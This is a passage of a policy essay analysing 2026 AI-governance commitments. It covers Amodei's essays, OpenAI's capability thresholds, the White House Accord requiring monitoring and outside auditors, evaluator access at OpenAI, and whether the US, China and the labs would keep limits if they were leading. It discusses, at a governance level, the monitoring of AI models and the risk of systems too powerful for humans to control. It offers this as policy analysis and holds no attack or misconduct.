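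Some politicians already consider Amodei's proposals inadequate. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to the second essay by promoting his and Bernie Sanders's bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Casar wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei could agree with that phrase, since he promises to stop if he concludes that safe development is impossible, but the two disagree about whether powerful AI has to be uncontrollable.

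On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. It suggested setting the thresholds with the help of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and asking at the first threshold whether people can still monitor the system. Amodei's waiting period would delay a developer but eventually let it continue, while OpenAI's threshold would stop a developer for as long as it couldn't meet the standard. Amodei also wants safety thresholds, so a law could include both.

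Altman's reasons sound moral as well as prudent. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he wrote, "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more". He gave up nothing by saying this, but his company also published its models' perplexity over time, which its competitors would have liked to know.

### What the White House Accord requires

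On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have an independent board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but there is no formal way to enforce it (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

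The accord covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. These could all contribute to a catastrophe, but the accord still lets a company build a system it can't control, as long as somebody audits the monitoring. Supporting the accord therefore requires much less than supporting the shared aim.

The companies have since accepted some deadlines. On 3 December they promised to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They only "aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An outsider can at least check whether a company has hired an auditor.

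Checking whether the auditor can see enough is harder. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, and presented this as fulfilling the accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, says that may be true but that the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier pledge. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that.

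These powers are useful, but they give outsiders less access than an employee has. Thezvi thinks Anthropic has also given its evaluators less access than it promised, because full access would expose trade secrets. This dispute is over trust and competition, among people who agree that outsiders should inspect the companies' work. It also shows how quickly an agreed phrase can come to mean less, since Amodei's second essay came only eleven weeks after his first.

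Some officials also distrust the companies' motives. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is investigating several AI companies, has warned that these companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Such a rule can still be a good one, but a company that wants to answer Ferguson could support rules that are strictest for the largest developers.

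### Would a leader still accept the limit?

Applying Rawls's stability test to these parties takes some guesswork, because none of them has yet been sure of staying ahead.

| Party | What it has accepted or proposed | If it were confident of leading |
|---|---|---|
| US government | A channel for reporting incidents, human involvement in major military decisions, a voluntary accord | It would probably keep these, but already rejects stricter limits while American companies lead |
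| Chinese government | Cooperation to keep AI under human control | Unknown, because a government that is behind has its own reasons to want limits |
| British government | An international compact with independent assessment | The test reveals little, because Britain is unlikely to lead |
| Anthropic | Evaluators, a 14-day wait and a delay in training | More likely to pause than if rivals were level with it, according to its own policy |
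| OpenAI | Evaluators and shared limits on capability | It says it would never give up human control, but nobody has tested this |

The American case is the most informative, because the United States leads now. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if it could not follow American developers closely. Chinese companies learn from American models and copy methods that American companies have already tried, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk therefore expects the United States to lose part of its lead under limits on computing power or automated research, but probably not all of it.

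If this estimate is right, Washington could accept some limits without waiting for a treaty. An administration that accepted the estimate and still refused limits would need another reason, such as doubt about the danger or a wish for the largest possible lead. But the estimate could be wrong, and a government that thinks AI will decide future wars would worry about losing even part of its lead.

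China has called for coordination while it is behind, as Rawls would expect of a party to a truce. Xi may still be sincere, since people who lack power often believe what they say about its dangers. China would give stronger evidence of commitment if it held back its own strongest developers or admitted foreign inspectors. Amodei's proposals give it little encouragement, because he wants both to coordinate with Beijing on safety and to tighten controls on the chips China needs to catch up. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably take this as a request that China stay behind permanently.

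Rawls feared that a party would drop the norm once it was strong enough to do without it. Anthropic's policy raises the opposite concern, because the company reserved the right not to pause when it lacked a significant lead. A company may feel that it can't wait when its rivals are only a month behind. For AI, the stability test should therefore also cover whether a party would keep the limit while somebody was about to overtake it. Under its current policy, Anthropic might not. The company also decides for itself whether its lead is significant, and nervous executives may never think it is.

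Personal ties between leaders are another weak support for the agreements. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump has two years left in office.

### Consensus, truce or words

The record so far is arguably the beginning of an overlapping consensus. OpenAI has said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future, and employees of rival companies have signed the same letter for different reasons. Burnham, Xi and the 22 governments that signed September's declaration at the UN all want people to stay in charge. Anthropic chose to delay its next model. But many who affirm this aim also have other commitments they might put above it. Young's objection to Rawls applies both to Amodei, who opposes a pause partly because an authoritarian state might get ahead, and to Anthropic,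 which abandoned its earlier promise under competitive pressure.

The relationship between Washington and Beijing looks more like a modus vivendi. Each government gains from hearing about the other's accidents, neither has accepted a limit that would weaken it, and both keep fighting over chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts consider the wider détente fragile too. The term fits the companies less well. In a modus vivendi, each side holds back in exchange for the other's restraint, but OpenAI paused in September without knowing what its competitors were doing. It complained about that afterwards, which suggests that it would like such an arrangement but doesn't have one.

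The sceptical view, that the parties have agreed only on words, is the most convincing account of the summits. The summits kept their signatories by weakening the commitments, the accord has no enforcement, and Altman's pledge on evaluators had shrunk within about two months. But several companies have stopped valuable work and let outsiders examine their systems, which they had no need to do if they cared only about how they sounded. Public promises have also helped critics. Without Altman's pledge, Thezvi could not have shown that OpenAI's arrangement fell short.

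The evidence best fits the view that the leading companies share an aim, and that most of them will make small sacrifices for it and might make larger ones if they could trust one another. Their willingness could be tested in January. If Anthropic's security is still inadequate then and a competitor has meanwhile released a better model, Amodei will have to decide whether to extend the delay.
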